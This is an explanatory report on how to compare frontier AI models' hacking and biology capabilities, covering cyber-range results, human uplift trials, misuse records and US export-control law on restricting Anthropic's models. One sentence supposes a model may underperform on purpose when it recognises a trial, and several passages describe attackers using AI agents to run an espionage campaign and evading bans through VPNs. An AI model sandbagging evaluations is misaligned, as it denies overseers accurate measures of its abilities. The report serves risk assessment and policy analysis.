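Two models can both be capable of a task but differ greatly in how often they succeed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 five attempts each at exploiting 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 181 of its 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. Both models can exploit Firefox flaws, but Opus 4.6, the older one, averaged about 125 attempts per success, compared with 1.4 for Mythos Preview.

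AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, allow a similar comparison between companies' models. One range is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

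A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Earlier reports, such as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, had put GPT-5.5 at two. The gap between six and three is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on AISI's expert-level tasks, at 71.4% to 68.6%.

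GPT-5.5 was much further behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites a benchmark of 41 browser flaws on which Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two. Mythos Preview also cost far more to run. A comparison of the two therefore needs to specify the task and the budget.

For an attacker who can keep trying, the average cost of a success is

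cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

A model that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $500 per success, more than one that costs $200 per attempt and always succeeds. Each failure may also alert the people defending the network. A model with a 60% success rate fails 0.7 times on average before its first success, one with a 30% rate fails 2.3 times, and one with a 10% rate fails nine times. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they probably understate how much reliability matters in a real attack.

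In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%.

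The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result describes the models rather than OpenAI's public product. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why it failed and the others succeeded. The error could still have made the network easier to break into than AISI intended.

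An all-or-nothing test can also exaggerate the gap between two models, because a model that completes most of the task scores the same as one that completes none of it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, found a smaller gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. On its hard challenges against real software and hardware, the success rate was 17% for Sol and 39% for Astra, and neither model solved any challenges in the top difficulty class. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so an official could not use the range to decide whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous.

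### How quickly the comparison ages

When AISI published its first results in April, Mythos Preview was the only model known to have completed the 32-step network attack. GPT-5.5 had completed it within weeks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in one of ten attempts in July. An official who restricted Mythos Preview in April because no other model could complete such an attack would have needed a different reason by summer. But Kimi K3 was still less reliable than a model that succeeded in six of ten attempts.

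In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy was supposed to last "for a lot longer" than it did.

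Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's internal tests in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

Newer models may pass an old test because they have already seen the answer. Anthropic and the security companies have published detailed accounts of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, and developers may have trained later models on them. A model released in late 2026 could recognise the FreeBSD flaw from memory and still be poor at finding new ones. Testers can avoid this by using unpublished flaws, but they need new ones each time, because a flaw stops being useful once they report it and the software's maintainers publish the fix.

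## Evidence on what users gain: human trials and misuse records

Attack success rates and tests on simulated networks measure what models can do, but they provide little evidence of what people manage to do with a model's help. Uplift trials are designed to measure this. Researchers randomly assign participants to either use a model or join a control group, then ask everyone to attempt the same task. The task, such as growing ordinary cells or writing a plan that nobody will carry out, is a safe stand-in for a dangerous one.

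Most published biology trials gave the control group only the internet, so they estimate how much a model helps compared with the internet alone, not compared with other models that are already available.

### Trials against the internet

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 11 to 13 points. Every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

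Anthropic concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the need for stronger protections, which seems sensible with groups this small. The trial could not have shown an uplift of 5 times, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also had an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

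Anthropic says it uses the internet as the control because it is the "most easily accessible alternative". That was reasonable for early trials, but it gets harder to defend as free chatbots become as easy to reach as a search engine.

A written plan also doesn't test laboratory work, where many novices would fail. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The researchers blocked the internet-only group from all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search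 results.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

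There were some signs that models helped. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and usually got further through a task even when they did not finish it. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They call this benefit modest, and warn against treating it as a worst case because models and people's skill in using them have both advanced since mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

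Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with several frontier models answered over 17% of questions correctly after statistical adjustment, compared with about 5% for novices limited to the internet. The study's headline figure, 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high with models. Models did not help on every test. On a long-form virology test, the group with models scored 53% and the control group scored 58%. In its summary of the study, Scale AI added that refusals did not seem to keep participants from most of the relevant information.

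The contrast with the laboratory trial is a problem for developers who rely on benchmarks. Equal scores on virology questions are fairly weak evidence that two models would help a novice equally in a laboratory, where both might help very little.

Human trials are rare and hard to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with having run one. A laboratory pilot from Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, but was too small to produce a statistically significant result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that developers' trials follow no common standard, and that measured uplift across the whole process of making a weapon has not risen steadily from one model to the next. One possible reason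 is that a model may perform below its ability when it recognises a trial.

### Trials of one model against another

Anthropic's trial does allow an indirect comparison between two models, because both groups had the same control. Dividing one uplift by the other gives

2.53 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 1.5

so Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.5 relative to the internet, but only 1.5 relative to Sonnet 4. Even the 1.5 is uncertain, partly because Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. Hong and colleagues' trial allows no such comparison, since participants could switch freely between three companies' models.

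Direct comparisons between different companies' models are very hard to find. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one, which the company ran before releasing its open-weight model Beam in November. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. There was no control group using only the internet. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group averaged 0.4.

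That difference came almost entirely from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average falls to about 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant and concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial doesn't support even that conclusion. It had no internet-only group, so it can't show whether either model helped. The many zeros may mean that the models were useless, or that five hours was too short for anyone. Only one of ten Beam users scored any points, but with so few users, the true share who could score might be as high as 45%.

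Refusals may also explain some of the gap. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. The two models scored almost the same on practical knowledge of human pathogens (61% and 60%), although Kimi K3 did better on some broader biology tests. If Beam's users scored poorly because it refused to help them, the result is much less reassuring for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing.

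Reflection AI cited the trial and its benchmark results in calling Beam's contribution to biological risk "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". The benchmarks give that claim some support, but the trial adds very little. Failing to find a difference between two models is weak evidence that there is none, particularly with ten people in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

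A better trial would have three groups: one with the internet alone, one that also has the best model already available, and one that also has the new model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as the gain over other publicly available research or tools, which seems to require the second group whenever capable models are already public. The developer should report the largest advantage for the new model that the results can't rule out, and let readers judge whether it is small enough. Until someone runs such trials at a reasonable size, any claim of "no added risk" is mostly an inference from benchmarks and reproduced outputs.

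### Records of real misuse

Uplift trials use volunteers and stand-in tasks, but companies that host models can also study what real misusers did. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the company finds misusers with classifiers that check requests and answers, and with tools that summarise large volumes of conversations.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

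The rise may partly reflect how Anthropic found and chose the accounts. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that detection may have improved. They also included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and someone who used Claude throughout an attack probably left more detail than someone who asked for a single script. A bigger limitation for comparisons between models is that the records cover only what people did with Claude. Some of the malware authors might have failed without it, and others might have written much the same code with GPT-5.5 or by hand.

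The most serious case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run much of the operation, and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many recognised attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software the attackers had built around Claude, which let it link the stages of an attack and choose the next step on its own.

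Testing whether other models could reproduce individual outputs from this campaign could therefore have been badly misleading. Other models could perhaps have written each script, but the important question was whether they could have kept the whole operation going. Any advantage from the attackers' custom software has since shrunk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated now works in a similar way, and that free software reproduces much of what the spies had to build.

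That report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. Safeguards may explain this, since Anthropic says they greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may instead have found the older models good enough, which would fit Anthropic's argument in June that less capable models could do what had alarmed the government. Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about two of the nine months, so people had less time to misuse it.

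### What developers can't see

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America.

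*OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. Much of the centre's published work seemed to come from local employees who did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The campaign would probably have lost little without ChatGPT.

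OpenAI, however, would not have seen the operators' reports to their bosses if the operators had written them with an open-weight model on their own computers. Those reports exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Restrictions that push misusers from monitored models to unmonitored ones can cause this loss of information even if they also make misuse harder.

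Developers also can't see much of what happens outside a conversation. They may see someone ask for malware without learning whether that person used it, or see a harmless request without knowing it is part of an attack. Intent can be unclear even when the developer sees everything the user typed. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists' research but couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate.

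Misuse records overrepresent hosted models whose developers look for misuse and publish what they find. When people run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 on their own hardware, no developer can monitor that use and report on it. The smaller number of reports of criminals using these models therefore does not show that they are safer than Claude.

### How access changes the risk of the same output

Even if two models give identical answers, one may be much harder to misuse than the other. The company behind a hosted model can ban an account, and identity checks make it harder for the same person to open another. If the company keeps conversation records, investigators can search them for connected accounts, though keeping them also reduces ordinary users' privacy. Real-time monitoring can stop an operation before it finishes. Anthropic now blocks some prohibited cyber requests as they arrive, while a verification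 programme lets approved defenders continue some work that attackers might also do. As a last resort, a company can withdraw a hosted model.

None of this applies to someone running downloaded weights on their own hardware. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can monitor its customers, but those customers can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

These controls matter more for long operations than for single answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model answers every harmful request, but each one carries an independent 2% risk of an immediate ban that comes before the answer. Someone who needs one answer will get it 98% of the time. If an operation needs n requests, the chance of finishing on one account is

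0.98<sup>n</sup>

which is about 36% for 50 requests and 2% for 200. The same operation on a self-hosted model with identical answers would never face a ban. A reproduction test that compared only the answers would rate the two models as equally dangerous.

A banned user may open another account and continue, so the effect of a ban depends on identity checks, which are far from perfect. The Russian operators used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. One criminal group in Anthropic's September report stole a victim's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Account suspensions also failed to stop the Government Accountability Office's covert testers. Controls on a hosted model make misuse slower, costlier and easier to discover, but a comparison should not treat them as a guarantee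 against it.

### Do misusers switch models?

A common objection is that controls on one model stop only careless users, because determined users will switch to whichever model has the weakest controls. If so, tight controls on Claude or ChatGPT do little to stop the most dangerous users, and developers of hosted models can fairly use open-weight models as the baseline for comparison.

There is some evidence that misusers combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator and notes that such actors may use different models at different points in their work. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider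 set of covert operations, so the campaign it refused to help plan was only one part of a much larger effort.

Combining models is different from switching models in response to a restriction, though. An operator may use one model for text and another for video because each is better at its job. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a Russian operation the company had exposed a year earlier had returned to OpenAI's models, while also using other companies' tools to make videos. Exposure had not been enough to drive these people to the least controlled model.

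Other misusers also went to some trouble to stay on hosted models. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned another group that had used VPNs to get around its restrictions. These people could have downloaded a free model instead, but they may have preferred ChatGPT's quality or convenience, or lacked the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves.

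But these examples come from a biased sample, because OpenAI and Anthropic can see misusers who stay or come back but not those who move to a self-hosted model. The most careful attackers are probably the most likely to leave. The records are good evidence that some misusers, including some who work for states, do not switch, but they can't be used to estimate what share do.

None of the company reports described here measured whether users switched to other models during the Fable 5 shutdown in June. Anthropic's September report covers that period, but it found no one using Fable 5 for cyberattacks, so there was no known group of attackers to follow. The shutdown would also have been a poor test of whether people move to open-weight models. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people had time to depend on it, and users still had access to Opus 4.8 from the same company.

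A better test would need several developers to compare how many harmful requests they detected before, during and after a model's withdrawal, without changing their detection methods. A rise at other companies would suggest switching. If requests fell everywhere, people might have given up or moved to models they hosted themselves, and the companies could not tell which from their own records. Companies that host open-weight models could help by sharing their figures, but these would still omit people who run the weights privately, who matter most to the objection. The shares of users who switch or give up, which determined the result in the earlier example of 1,000 misusers, therefore remain guesses for any real model.

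## What export-control law says about items available elsewhere

Export-control officials were arguing about substitutes long before AI. If the United States stops a company from selling a machine tool to a foreign factory, and the factory buys an equally good one from another country, the company loses a sale but the factory is barely affected. Foreign availability means that people can get a comparable item from abroad despite a control. US law has a formal test for it, but the test probably did not bind the officials who restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The test would also have excluded GPT-5.5, the first comparator Anthropic named.

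### The legal basis of the June letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, but it can also send one company a private letter imposing a licence requirement that applies at once. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the June 12 letter to Anthropic as one.

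Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

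Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, covers military-intelligence use by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The Harvard Law Review found this an odd basis for an order that also covered people from every other country, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), fits better. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But it covers only technologies the government has identified through a process set out earlier in the section.

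### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Under the Act, a company exports an item by sending it out of the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a "deemed export". It isn't obvious that Anthropic did either when Fable 5 answered a question from a user in Paris, or from a French engineer in San Francisco, since the model's weights stayed on the company's servers. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, not possession of the technology.

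Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the bill's passage as a sign that the existing rules did not clearly cover remote use, although it considers the government's overall legal framework plausible.

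The government could reply that access to a model can eventually amount to a release, because someone who collects enough of its answers can train a similar model on them. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review answers that the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

The government could also argue that some individual outputs are controlled technology. The Act's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so instructions for using controlled hacking software might qualify. This is probably the government's best argument about hazardous outputs, but it poorly supports a letter that restricted two whole models, because most of what people ask Fable 5 to write has nothing to do with controlled items.

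The relevant comparison also depends on which item the law is taken to control. If it is the model's weights, they should be compared with another model's weights. If it is a specific output, Anthropic's reproduction test applies directly. If it is access to a running model, officials should look at which other services a foreign user can reach.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls, arguing among other things that the models' outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has largely protected from economic sanctions. According to a Harvard Law Review article, export-control rules lack that protection. However, section 4813 of the U.S. Code (2021) generally bars Commerce from using the Act to control anything the sanctions law protects this way, so the argument may be stronger than the article suggests.

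### What officials must take into account

Congress accepted part of the developer's usual argument when it wrote the Act. The policy statement in the U.S. Code says that controls the United States imposes alone on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and that the government should therefore limit them to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests.

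Section 4817 of the U.S. Code is more specific. When the government identifies an emerging technology, it must take into account:

- how the technology is developing in foreign countries
- how controls might affect its development in the United States
- how effective controls would be at limiting its spread to foreign countries

The process must also include a period for public comment.

The law only requires officials to consider these factors. An official could take into account that Chinese models were nearly as good as Fable 5 and restrict it anyway. But the third factor may make American models relevant too. If a user in Brazil who lost access to Fable 5 could get the same hazardous output from GPT-5.5, another American model, the restriction would do less to limit the technology's spread.

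### The four criteria for foreign availability

A separate Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (15 CFR Part 768), has more force. It lets anyone with credible evidence ask BIS at any time to assess whether a controlled item is available abroad. If the Commerce Secretary finds that it is, the Secretary must lift the national-security control or approve the licence in question, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding.

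The claimant must show that an alternative item meets all four criteria. The item must be available in fact, which means that the country in question produces it or can get it from a third country. It must also come from a source outside US jurisdiction, be of comparable quality, and be available in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective.

BIS wrote these criteria for physical goods and conventional software, and its examples of useful evidence include catalogues, shipping documents and exhibits at trade fairs. Applying the criteria to AI therefore takes some interpretation, and the table gives one reading.

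| Criterion | Foreign hosted model | Foreign open-weight model | Output obtained with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | Yes, in countries the provider serves, but it may withdraw access | Yes, almost everywhere once people have copies | Yes, if users there can get the same output from a foreign model |
| Non-US source | Yes, if the provider is outside US jurisdiction | Yes, if the developer is outside US jurisdiction | Depends on who runs or developed the other model |
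| Sufficient quantity | Depends on the provider's capacity and account limits | Copies are unlimited, but the hardware to run them is not | One copy may be enough, because people can share it |
| Comparable quality | Must match the abilities that prompted the control | Must match those abilities, possibly after further training | Fairly easy to show for one output, but weak evidence about others |

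The requirement for a foreign source would have excluded most of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic said that eight models could reproduce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, but seven were American, so only Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could have counted. The requirement has some logic, because the government could have restricted the American models too.

Even Kimi's status might have been contested. The regulation calls for claimants to describe how far the foreign item relies on US technology, and ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the White House later accused Moonshot of distillation, or training on another model's answers. But such reliance does not automatically disqualify an item. If anyone can download a model, its origins make little difference to whether restricting Fable 5 would work.

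Comparable quality is the hardest criterion to apply. It covers an item's function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, so the result depends on what the government was trying to prevent. Kimi K2.7 was probably comparable if the aim was to keep foreigners from getting the outputs in Amazon's report, but no open-weight model came close in June if the aim was to keep Mythos-level hacking ability from them.

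ComplexDiscovery wrote that a Chinese model had matched top American systems by the end of July. A claimant would still need to show that the model matched them at hacking. Kimi K3, released that month, was well behind the strongest American models in simulated network attacks.

The regulation defines comparable quality partly by the characteristics on BIS's public control list, but Commerce had restricted Fable 5 by letter instead of listing it. The official comparing the models would therefore have had to choose the performance standard with little guidance from the rules.

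### Whether the tests bind an interim letter

In practice, the foreign-availability procedure could not have helped Anthropic in June. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide a claim, and Part 768 does not suspend the control in the meantime.

Commerce might also have argued that the procedure did not apply. It covers only items that the government controls for national-security purposes, and a letter about military-intelligence uses may not put an item in that category. Commerce could also have objected that Part 768 rests on an older export law, but that argument is weaker because the 2018 Act kept existing rules in force and requires Commerce to have such a process.

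Even a successful claim of foreign availability may not end a control quickly. The president can keep the control for six months anyway and extend that by up to a year, and nobody can appeal the president's decision. Meanwhile, the president must negotiate with the governments of the countries where the substitute comes from. If the talks fail to end the substitute's availability, Bureau of Industry and Security rules require the bureau to lift the control.

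Section 4817 supports a stronger objection to the letter, because it allows interim controls only on technology that has been through the identification process. Four House members from both parties raised this on June 18 in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which asks whether Commerce had completed the required interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Commerce could answer that section 4813 separately lets it notify individual companies that they need a licence, and that an emergency control would be of little use if it had to wait for public comments.

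Getting a court to decide this would also be difficult, because the Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it had ignored a relevant factor.

The House members also asked Commerce whether only one model had the worrying capability or whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had it too, and whether officials had judged them all by the same standard. For anyone who suspects favouritism, these questions are more useful than those in Part 768 because they cover American rivals. A rival's similar output can show that the government is treating two companies differently for no good reason, even if it doesn't show that Fable 5 is available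 from abroad.

When Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, it cited its evaluation of "diversion risks" (the danger that the model would reach the wrong users) and Lutnick's finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. It did not cite other models as a reason for easing the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also quotes Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases.

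In 1996, when Commerce took over export controls on many encryption products, a presidential order exempted those products as a group from the foreign-availability test. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, states that officials could not disclose the relevant facts, or let courts review them, without revealing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability but no longer had to. A future president might give the same reason for exempting AI models, since much of the evidence about their hacking ability is also secret.

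### Rules with a baseline built in

In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a comparison with open-weight models into the export control itself, rather than waiting for companies to prove that substitutes existed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for some companies and destinations. The control covered models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, a threshold BIS considered a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones were also exempt, even above the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's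 *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Suppose that in March a company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations that was more powerful than any open-weight model. The company would need a licence to export the model's weights. If another developer published a more powerful open-weight model in June, the closed model would no longer be controlled, and nobody would have to spend months proving foreign availability. The open-weight model's country of origin apparently did not matter, so an American release could end the control on another American company's closed model. That makes sense, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, wherever they come from.

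This benchmark's weakness is that it measured how powerful a model was overall. An open-weight model could be better than a closed one in general but worse at designing pathogens or breaking into networks. The rule might then have lifted the control on a closed model that was still unusually dangerous in one field.

The rule also did not restrict access through apps and programming interfaces. If it had been in force in June 2026, Anthropic might have needed a licence to send Fable 5's weights abroad, but ordinary foreign users could have kept using the model. The June letter therefore restricted much more than the rule that the Trump administration had abandoned as too burdensome. Commerce announced the end of the Diffusion rule on May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. Reddie describes the rule's control on model weights as "currently not enforced".

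AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that China's draft export controls, published in October, would also exempt AI technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. This exemption is narrower than the one in the American Diffusion rule, which exempted a secret model from control if a better one was public. Under the Chinese draft, a company could not export a secret model merely because a similar one was free to download.

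US rules have a comparable exception for software that its maker has distributed widely. A Harvard Law Review piece suggested that Anthropic might have been able to use it for Fable 5. That seems doubtful if the controlled item was the model itself, because Anthropic had given many people access to Fable 5 but not to its weights.

### Whether controlling one supplier is futile

Critics of the June order argued that it could not achieve much while foreigners had other ways to get the same help. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people can hide their location and that an American could pass Fable 5's answers to a foreigner. It also complained that the government took no action against GPT-5.5, although the technique used on Fable 5 worked on that model too. According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 did not need a bypass.

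R Street also warned that other countries would see American models as unreliable and build their own. This may be the most important part of the futility argument, because a control can create the foreign substitutes that later make it useless. The effect would take years and be hard to attribute to one order, so officials can easily ignore it.

Supporters of controls can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. BIS made this argument for the Diffusion rule, writing that a staged release would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced weights spread. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model can fix 150 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, they will find 400 flaws instead of 1,000.

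That benefit depends on defenders keeping the model. If the control also takes it away from them, and they have nothing equally good, attackers will still find all 1,000 flaws when they catch up. The June order initially had this problem because it also cut off the partners who used Mythos 5 for defence. Restoring access for trusted organisations two weeks later made the delay argument much stronger. The argument fails if attackers already have an equivalent model, because the control then gives defenders no extra time.

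A control is more likely to be useful when the available substitutes are only partial. A foreign attacker who has to use a less reliable model can still do harm but will spend more and fail more often. Someone who restricts the most capable model needs to show only that the remaining difference between the models is worth the burden on legitimate users, not that the other models are harmless.

Controls can also give officials bargaining power. Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases might be valuable even if every output in Amazon's report was available elsewhere. Similarly, the president can keep a control for up to 18 months, partly to allow negotiations with foreign suppliers. With AI, 18 months may be too long to be useful, since open-weight models could match the controlled model before the talks end. Negotiations may also be pointless if people have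 already downloaded the substitute.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help after developers publish weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. The Diffusion rule also restricted the advanced chips that companies need to train large models. Restricting chips is more promising than trying to control copies of a published file. US policy still treated open-weight models more lightly. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials in August 2026 previewed a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. It exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering including them.

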